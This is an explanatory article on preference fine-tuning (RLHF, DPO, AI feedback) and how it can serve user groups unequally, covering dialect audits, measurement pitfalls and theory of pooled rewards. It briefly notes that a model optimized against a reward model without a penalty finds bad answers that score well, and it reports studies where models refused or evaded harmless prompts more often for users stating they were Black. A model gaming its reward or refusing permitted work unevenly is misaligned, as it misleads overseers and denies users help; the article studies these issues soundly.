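# Whose preferences RLHF encodes: evidence from unequal outcomes across user groups

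## How preference fine-tuning works and where user groups enter

In preference fine-tuning, one stage of building a chatbot, developers train a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments come from particular people or from other language models, but anyone can use the finished chatbot. Researchers therefore ask whose preferences the training encodes, and whether the chatbot works less well for some groups of users as a result.

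Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, about specific products. Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases when the questions included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the questions left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases, searching for other products instead of answering. Leaving out "is" follows a regular grammatical rule of African American English (AAE) and of Singaporean English, so shoppers who write AAE may well get search results where those who write Standard American English (SAE) would usually get an answer.

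The researchers produced the dialect versions with rule-based software, so the result applies to text in AAE, not directly to the people who speak it. They also tested a finished product, so the failure could come from the underlying model's initial training text, later training on example answers, training on preferences, or the search system that Amazon built around the model. The evidence has to show whether fine-tuning narrows such differences between groups, widens them or moves them elsewhere, and how much of the effect comes from the people who gave the judgments.

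### The training stages

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

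Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts and good answers to them, then train the model to predict those answers token by token. By imitating them, the model learns to respond with an answer, but it gets no information about which answers to avoid.

In preference fine-tuning, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person who rates or compares answers to produce training data) marks which is better as a whole. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because the annotator only judges it against the alternatives. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

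OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that later systems adapted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for another set of 33,000. A third set, of 31,000 prompts, had no human labels because a second model scored the outputs.

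That second model is the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. To fit those numbers to the annotators' choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every reward would not change the probabilities.

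During training the reward model scores the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ to each prompt $x$, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. This quantity is large when the reward model prefers the answer that the annotator rejected. The reward depends on the prompt and the answer, and nothing in the standard formula records who made the judgment. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, the reward model still gives each answer one score.

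Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers hold this process back with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the aim is to maximize

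$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward only estimates what people like, and a model trained to maximize it without this limit will find bad answers that score well.

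The procedure predates today's chatbots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four candidate texts. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then tuned the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. In some runs, they also collected new labels from people during tuning.

### DPO and AI feedback

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Its starting point is a mathematical fact about the objective above, which is that the best possible model has a known form:

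$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the probability that the reference model gave to an answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they add up to one. To solve this equation for the reward, let $s(y)$ stand for the shift in an answer's probability: the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. For the best possible model, the reward is then

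$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(s(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. What remains contains only the probabilities of the two language models, and developers can train directly on the pairs by reducing

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)\Big)$$

DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and many openly available models have used it. It uses the same preference pairs and relies on the same assumption about them, so it changes little about whose preferences count.

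A bigger change is to use AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers instead of human annotators. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments as consistent but biased, so that a model's quirks enter the training data systematically.

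AI feedback is already common in the models that researchers study. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared four chat models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Only Meta's Llama 2 Chat was trained on human preferences. The other three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) were trained on feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4, so a survey of annotators' backgrounds could not directly explain how well they work for different users.

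Human preferences still enter indirectly when AI feedback is used. In Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback that Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answer fits them better. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the designers' preferences enter through the choice of principles. How the judging model applies a word such as "harmful" then depends on patterns in its training text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, ideally representative of the public, chooses the principles.

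Current recipes combine these methods and add others. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The leading companies publish much less. According to Lambert, nobody outside these companies knows what balance of human and AI preference data they use, though the companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

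### Where a group can gain an advantage

Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular set of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values in general. They also tested the model on annotators who had produced none of the training data, and these annotators preferred it to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. This is some evidence that the model does not suit only the 40 original annotators, but it does not show how people unlike either group would judge the model.

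How much the make-up of the annotation workforce matters depends on which of three roles, as Coyne distinguishes them, the developers want it to fill. Annotators may extend the developers' judgment to more cases than the developers have time for. They may provide independent evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne reads InstructGPT as an example of the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Recruiting from more countries or communities would probably change less than one might hope under that kind of screening, because it tends to remove the people most likely to judge differently. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, researchers mostly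 let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, so the workers' backgrounds could have more influence.

Annotation instructions also encode preferences. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that such wording leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, their own sense of the words or the standards of their community. Developers must then combine the annotators' answers. If they take a majority vote on each pair of outputs, they discard the minority's judgment before training starts.

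Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version on OpenAI's website. These prompts were mostly in English and capped at 200 per user. Apart from the contractors, who wrote some prompts themselves, people who were not customers had almost no influence on which tasks were used in training.

Datasets with similar purposes can differ sharply in their mix of dialects and languages. Ryan and colleagues ran language identification on two SFT datasets for English-language assistants. UltraChat was 99.9% English. The makers of the Tülu 2 data had meant it to be English, but about 13% of it was not, largely because it included conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Even so, it had only 71 examples in Bengali, and UltraChat had none. Nobody had expressed a preference against Bengali speakers, but a group can lose out at this stage simply because a filter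 was strict or a source was convenient.

The last place where user groups enter is the base model, which is trained before preference fine-tuning begins. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a count by Deas and colleagues in which AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. The effects of this scarcity can outlast fine-tuning. The formula for the best model under RLHF and DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that increases with the reward, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives will stay rare unless its reward is very high. If a base model handles AAE questions badly, even unbiased annotators may leave the problem in place, especially if they never see a prompt in AAE.

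### Signs of a user's group, and what can differ

A model cannot directly observe who is typing, so it relies on signs in the text or in stored information. Four signs recur in the research: a stated identity ("I'm a Black man"), a name held by the system (as when ChatGPT's memory feature has stored it), the user's dialect, and the user's language. Stated identities are easy to test but rare in ordinary use, whereas every message is in some dialect. Names suggest gender and race with varying reliability, and a test that changes only the name misses any differences in how people write or what they ask about.

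These signs are not interchangeable, even when they point to the same group. Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, over 2,000 prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. In one condition the user said he was Black, and in another he opened with a sentence in AAE without stating his race. Stating the identity raised the refusal rate, while the dialect brought it close to zero, which is good evidence that a test using one sign cannot replace a test using another. The study is weaker evidence about how the models treat people who actually write AAE, because the researchers composed the opening sentence (it begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

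Responses to users can differ in three main ways. Answer quality is whether the response is correct, clear and relevant, and the Rufus failures are of this kind. Refusal means the model declines to help, which fails a user with a harmless question but is the right response to some dangerous ones. Stereotyped content repeats a harmful generalization about a group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, gives the example of a chatbot that advises Mary to become a nurse and John, who sent the same message, to become a doctor.

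A model can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality between users with male and female names, yet in one older model, more than 2% of the story-writing response pairs they compared showed a harmful gender stereotype. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, the AAE prompts that were refused less often also drew more negative content, particularly on politics and religion. A gap (a difference in an outcome between two user groups) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome was measured.

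A model can answer user groups differently without putting any of them at a disadvantage. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that in some applications, answers from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 differed significantly by the user's ethnicity or gender on more than half of the questions. That figure alone does not show which groups got better answers.

Finally, the group a user belongs to is distinct from the group the user asks about. Eloundou and colleagues distinguish "first-person" fairness, which is fairness to the user, from "third-person" fairness to people whom a system ranks or describes, such as job applicants. One conversation can involve both. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the answer affects each of them. Training can also affect the two kinds of fairness differently. Ryan and colleagues put opinionated questions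 about countries to the reward model behind Starling, and it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. The language model that its developers tuned with those rewards did not seem to pick up the bias. In either model, a low score for a country may or may not go along with worse answers for the people who write from there.

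## How an audit measures a gap and traces it to fine-tuning

Harvey and colleagues found a gap in Rufus but could not tell which stage of training had produced it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem for all audits of how chatbots treat their users. To separate the effects of the stages, researchers have to run the same test on a model before and after each one.

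### Measuring the change in a gap

The test consists of matched pairs, which are two prompts with the same content that differ only in a sign of the user's group. Researchers put the pairs to the base model, then to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that SFT produced, and finally to the one that preference fine-tuning produced. They calculate the gap each time, and the result of the audit is the change in the gap from one stage to the next. If $a$ is the accuracy for the better-served group and $b$ the accuracy for the other, the change over one stage is

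$$(a_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{after}}) - (a_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

A negative number means that the stage narrowed the gap. The subtraction also removes the effect of some faults in the test. For example, if the AAE questions are slightly harder to understand than the SAE ones, this cancels out as long as it lowers $b$ by the same number of points before and after the stage.

The design needs intermediate checkpoints, which most companies keep private. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its OLMo models, and researchers have used these to trace other biases stage by stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested which training stage introduces a bias toward harmless options. In the 32B Instruct model, the bias stayed flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. In the 32B Think model, which went through the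 same stages, it stayed near its base value throughout. The preference data for Instruct ranked chat answers, while the data for Think paired a strong reasoning model's output with a weak one's, so the cause was probably the content of the preference data rather than DPO itself.

Checking every stage also helps separate the effects of SFT from those of preference fine-tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a different set of biases in Olmo-3-7B. The total proportion of bias roughly doubled at SFT, to 35.8%, then rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An auditor who compared only the base and final models might have attributed the increase to preference training, although most of it occurred during SFT.

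Where developers have not released checkpoints, researchers sometimes compare two related models. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, with its predecessor GPT-3, which had none. This is weaker evidence because GPT-3.5 also had newer pretraining text. Even models with the same training text can differ by chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Overall scores on one stereotype test varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19.

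The change in the gap over one training stage is the combined effect of its prompts, annotators, instructions and algorithm, so even a clear measurement of that change does not show whose preferences caused it. To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers have to retrain the model with feedback from different people and keep everything else fixed.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Whether a gap has grown can depend on how one calculates it. The invented numbers in this table show a model that improves a great deal for both groups during fine-tuning.

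| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for group A | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy for group B | 30% | 74% |
| Absolute gap | 10 points | 6 points |
| Ratio of error rates (B to A) | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Ratio of accuracies (A to B) | 1.33 | 1.08 |

After fine-tuning, group A's error rate falls from 60% to 20% and group B's from 70% to 26%. The absolute gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the relative gap grows. A user in group B was 17% more likely than one in group A to get a wrong answer before fine-tuning and is 30% more likely afterwards. The two measures move in opposite directions because group B's error rate fell by more points (44 against 40), while group A's fell by a larger share (67% against 63%).

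Health researchers know this problem well, because death and disease rates often fall for rich and poor together. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, point out that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when rates in both populations rise or fall together. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* adds that the size of a relative measure depends on whether one counts the presence of a disease or its absence. In the table, the ratio of error rates gets worse while the ratio of accuracies gets better, although both are calculated from the same answers.

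Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found no consensus on which measure is most meaningful. For chatbots, the choice can depend on the harm that errors cause. If each wrong answer does about the same damage, the absolute gap is the better measure because it counts the extra wrong answers one group receives, such as 100 per 1,000 questions before fine-tuning and 60 after. The ratio of error rates is better for showing how the remaining errors are divided between groups. It matters most when errors have become rare but serious, as in medical advice, where a gap of one percentage point could mean that one group faces twice the risk.

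Ratios are unreliable for very rare outcomes. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* notes that when the denominator is small, any change in the numerator produces a large relative change. If a model refuses 1 in 1,000 harmless questions from one group and 3 in 1,000 from another, the ratio is three, but it is based on only a few answers. It is safest to publish the rates themselves, so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* warns that studies which report only one of these could bias judgments about progress.

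### What can distort the result

A base model that gets almost everything wrong cannot show a large gap. Suppose it answers 2% of SAE questions and 1% of AAE questions correctly, and fine-tuning raises these figures to 60% and 50%. The gap appears to have grown by nine points, but fine-tuning may only have taught the model to answer questions at all, which made an existing weakness in AAE visible. On multiple-choice tests, the same problem arises when the base model scores near chance, which is 25% with four options. Yahia and colleagues had this problem with BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, because early checkpoints often failed to produce a valid answer even after five worked examples. They relied instead on tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, which work on any checkpoint.

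Another solution is to start the comparison after SFT, as Eloundou and colleagues did, because earlier models may not behave like chatbots. The model's growing competence can still affect the result. When asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning told a user named Melissa about the ratio of adults to infants, and told Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of answers proves nothing about bias, as the researchers say, but it illustrates how a model can treat users more equally simply by getting the answer right.

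Measuring refusals requires a later baseline for a similar reason. A base model only continues text, so its failure to answer is not a refusal. The SFT checkpoint is usually the earliest sensible baseline. Auditors must also decide what counts as a refusal. Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit, such as "I cannot". In the rest, the model avoided the task in other ways, such as asking for the full prompt. Since the prompts were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, some of those replies may have been reasonable requests for clarification, but the model made them far more often to users who said they were Black.

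Chatbots also vary their answers from one attempt to the next. If a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name, then a quarter of all random pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering. OpenAI's stereotype measure therefore subtracts the pairs that give the woman engineering and the man education. Variation matters even more when measuring a change in a gap, which combines four estimates. In the invented example above, with 1,000 questions per group at each stage and independent errors, the 95% margin of error on the four-point narrowing would be about 5.6 points, so the audit could not rule out no change. Ruling that out would take about 2,000 questions per group at each stage. Matched pairs reduce the number somewhat, because both groups get the same easy and hard questions.

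Many audits use a language model to grade the answers, and this judge can itself be biased. When Eloundou and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding which group had received each answer and asking the judge which answer would stereotypically go to which group. Its ratings then correlated with human ratings strongly for gender (0.86), less strongly for comparisons of Black and White names (0.67), and weakly for Hispanic and White names (0.34). A finding of little racial bias from such a judge therefore deserves less confidence than the same finding about gender. Haq and Saldías avoided judge models and measured how similar each answer was to the original Wikipedia text, which is easier to reproduce but is a poor measure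 of whether an answer is helpful.

Dialect text can itself introduce error. Software that applies grammatical rules to SAE sentences may produce combinations that no AAE speaker would write, and a model might respond to the oddness rather than the dialect. Researchers can instead have people rewrite AAE speakers' messages in SAE, though a careless rewrite can change the meaning or tone. As controls, Hofmann and colleagues repeated their tests with Appalachian English and with texts containing random noise. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text adequately explained their results for AAE.

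An audit that makes enough comparisons will find a gap somewhere. If a researcher tests 66 kinds of task at the usual 5% threshold and no real gap exists, about three will still look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and Eloundou and colleagues applied it when they searched for features that distinguished answers to different groups. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing the measures in advance. In their own study of Chilean names, which covered nine subjects and three models, they did not correct across all the comparisons, and they present the patterns across subjects as descriptive. Their clearest result, in employment advice, does not generalize easily because GPT-4o mini was more positive toward users with high-status names and Qwen 2.5 toward users with low-status names.

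### Matched-guise probing

Matched-guise probing avoids several of these problems because it does not require the model to answer anything. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models from the matched-guise technique, which sociolinguists developed for people. In the original technique, listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. If the content is the same, differences in the judgments reflect attitudes to the dialects or languages.

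The audit began with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standardized American English version that had the same meaning. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The audit put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompt never mentions race. The words came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies beginning in 1933 in which American students picked adjectives to describe ethnic groups.

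For a trait $x$, a prompt wording $v$ and $n$ pairs of an AAE text $t_a^i$ and an SAE text $t_s^i$, the association score is

$$q(x; v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{P(x \mid v(t_s^i))}$$

Suppose for one pair the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the SAE text. The log ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. If the two probabilities are equal for a second pair, its log ratio is zero, and the average over the two pairs is about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE, and a negative score means it associates the trait more with SAE. The researchers averaged over several prompts because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities unpredictably.

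They also ran a version with unrelated tweets in the two dialects. Matched texts isolate grammar and vocabulary, but AAE and SAE speakers also tend to write about different things, and those differences would also be present when a system screens job applicants' posts. Results from matched texts may therefore underestimate the harm outside the laboratory, but the effects of dialect and topic can't be separated when the texts are unmatched. The results were broadly consistent, so the researchers combined them.

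Stereotype strength is the average score of the adjectives that people applied to African Americans in 1933 minus the average score of all the other adjectives. This number can be compared before and after fine-tuning. The subtraction matters because an average change across all adjectives does not show whether a model became more prejudiced. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and calculated how far the association scores moved. With matched texts, trait scores rose by 0.175 on average when DPO came straight after pretraining, and by 0.053 when SFT came first. These averages combine flattering and insulting words, so to check for prejudice the researchers compared each trait's score with how favorable people consider the trait.

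The method suits stage-by-stage audits because even a base model gives every word a probability. But companies often do not reveal these probabilities for their commercial models, and Hofmann and colleagues had to modify or skip some tests on GPT-4. The method is also limited because its score measures what a model associates with a speaker, not how well it serves that speaker as a user.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models repeated each rating five times, and the researchers used the majority score. The rating gap between AAE and SAE was larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. An audit that switched from separate to joint ratings between two training stages could easily mistake this effect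 for a result of training.

### What each sign of a group can show

Each of the four signs of a user's group supports a different conclusion.

| What the auditor changes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whether the model treats users differently because of a name it has stored | Whether the model reacted to gender, ethnicity or class |
| Stated profile | Whether the model reacts to an identity that the user declares | How it treats the many users who never declare one |
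| Dialect | Whether the model serves or judges people differently because of how they write | How it treats group members who write in SAE |
| Language, by translation | Whether the model does worse in some languages | Whether the translation made the question harder, and how speakers of one language differ |

Names are especially likely to mix signals. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of María Quispe, a name that suggests both an ethnicity and a social class in Chile. They regard this as part of how names work in real life and advise researchers to read the result as a response to everything the name suggests.

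Two studies found that the measured gap between groups depends on the cue used to signal a user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), cues for the same group shifted a model's behavior in ways that correlated only moderately, and the gap between groups changed in both size and direction with the cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue. Average responses correlated strongly across them, but the disparities between groups still differed, and very explicit cues produced the largest. An audit must therefore use the same cue at every stage of training.

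A more natural alternative is to place part of a real user's conversation before the test question, as *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* did. This preserves the way people write but also brings in the topics they discussed. The switch to the test question may be more abrupt than in ordinary use, and the question itself is worded the same for everyone.

### Identical or adapted answers

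A difference between groups counts as a possible fault under all these measures, but researchers disagree about when it is one. Eloundou and colleagues present both sides of whether a chatbot should adapt its answers to a user's name. A simple argument for ignoring a name's associations is that a chatbot cannot reliably infer gender or race from it. But if an answer that takes them into account is more useful to the average person with that name, adapting it may serve users better. Ratings for racial stereotypes were generally low in their study, except for restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might welcome that suggestion and others would find it insulting.

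The case for adapting answers is stronger when users state something relevant. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots*, observe that a proper answer sometimes depends on the user's identity. A person who mentions being pregnant should get different advice about medicines. But relevant facts often also reveal social status. Abeliuk and colleagues note that a user who says she is vice president of strategy at a consulting firm reveals both her professional interests and her high status, and that current methods for reducing bias cannot separate their effects on the answer. Forcing equal answers could then remove useful context along with the unfair treatment.

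Requiring identical answers also means choosing whose answer becomes the standard. Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce dialect bias by training models to give an AAE tweet the trait scores of its SAE version. This is reasonable for ratings of intelligence, since the two tweets mean the same thing. If a developer applied the same method to a chatbot's answers, everyone would get the answer that suits SAE speakers, and the measured gap would be zero even if AAE speakers found that answer stiff or unclear.

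Auditors can resolve much of the dispute over whether a difference is bias or personalization by judging the parts of an answer separately. Whether a jacket is machine washable does not depend on who asks, so a difference in accuracy is a fault under either view. Tone, examples and recommendations may reasonably vary, and members of the group concerned are best placed to judge them by comparing the adapted answer with the standard one without knowing which is which. Separating the parts lets an audit catch worse advice to some users without penalizing preference fine-tuning for teaching a model to adapt well.

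## Theory: one reward for groups that disagree

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score for every user if the prompt doesn't indicate the user's group. Theorists have worked out how this affects groups that prefer different answers.

### A worked example

Two groups of annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt. The larger group supplies 70% of the judgments and prefers A with probability 0.8. The smaller group supplies 30% and prefers A with probability 0.1. The proportion of all judgments that favor A is

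$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of $\log(0.59/0.41)$, or about 0.36, fits this rate. Fitting each group separately would give a difference of 1.39 for the larger group and −2.20 for the smaller one. The pooled reward puts A slightly ahead, although the larger group strongly prefers A and the smaller group prefers B even more strongly.

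Preference fine-tuning then turns this reward into behavior. According to the formula for the best possible model, the odds of A against B after training are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.59}{0.41}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If that model is evenly split and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model produces A 59% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so odds of 1.44 become odds of 38, and the model produces A about 97% of the time.

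This happens because the training objective is the average reward, with no term for matching the annotators' proportions. The model gains 0.36 points each time it produces A instead of B. Without the penalty, the best policy is therefore to produce A every time, and a weak penalty changes that only slightly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a 51% to 49% split. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that strong optimization can magnify errors in how judgments are combined, even when those errors look minor in the reward model.

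The outcome also depends heavily on how many of the judgments come from each group. If the two groups supplied equal numbers, the pooled rate would be 0.45, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the model would produce A only 12% of the time. The model produces A more than half the time only if the larger group supplies more than about 57% of the judgments. Near that threshold, recruiting a more balanced pool changes which group loses, but it doesn't give both groups what they want.

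*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a near-tie causes the same abrupt switch in Nash learning from human feedback. This alternative to RLHF has no reward model and looks for a policy that annotators would not, on average, rank below any other. With two possible answers, the model always gives the one the majority prefers, however small the majority, unless a penalty limits how far training can move the model from its starting point.

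### When the starting model is already lopsided

The example assumed an evenly split starting model, which is unusual. This table shows how often the trained model would produce A from other starting points, with the same pooled rate of 59%.

| Starting probability of A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 81% |
| 50% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.7% |

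A strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior, which may have little to do with anyone's preferences. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives one of the answers and training doesn't change that. This can happen even when the reward model represents the annotators' preferences perfectly.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the researchers sampled pairs of answers and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is part of the cause, since the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every extra token.

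They replaced the usual penalty with one that favors varied output. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match. But even a perfect match would not serve both groups in the worked example, because everyone would get A 59% of the time, including members of the group that prefers B nine times out of ten.

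### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward must misrepresent a group whose preferences are distinctive. If $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ for those of the reward that fits group $u$, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \geq \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the judgments, $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's numerical features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups and one pair of answers, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their preference rates, which is 0.7 in the worked example. The numerator is then 0.49 for the smaller group and 0.21 for the larger one. These equal the distances from the pooled rate of 0.59 to the groups' own rates of 0.1 and 0.8.

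The researchers extend this bound to the trained language model. The model scores lower on group $u$'s own reward than a model trained for that group alone, and the guaranteed gap grows as the group's share shrinks. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that is linear in the features. "Impossibility" is a strong name for this result, because the proof shows that some loss is unavoidable when groups differ but not that the loss is large in practice.

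Their experiments give an idea of how large the effect is when preferences conflict. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups, each instructed to prefer different things, and the researchers varied how many judgments came from each group.

| Ratio of majority to minority annotators | Reward model's accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
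| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time the ratio reached 2:1. Accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually preferred the answer that the minority rejected.

### More than two answers: the Borda count

When annotators compare more than two answers, a pooled reward does not always follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of answer $a$ is its average probability of winning a comparison:

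$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes that the annotator's identity is "hidden context", meaning that it affects the judgment but is not an input to the reward model.

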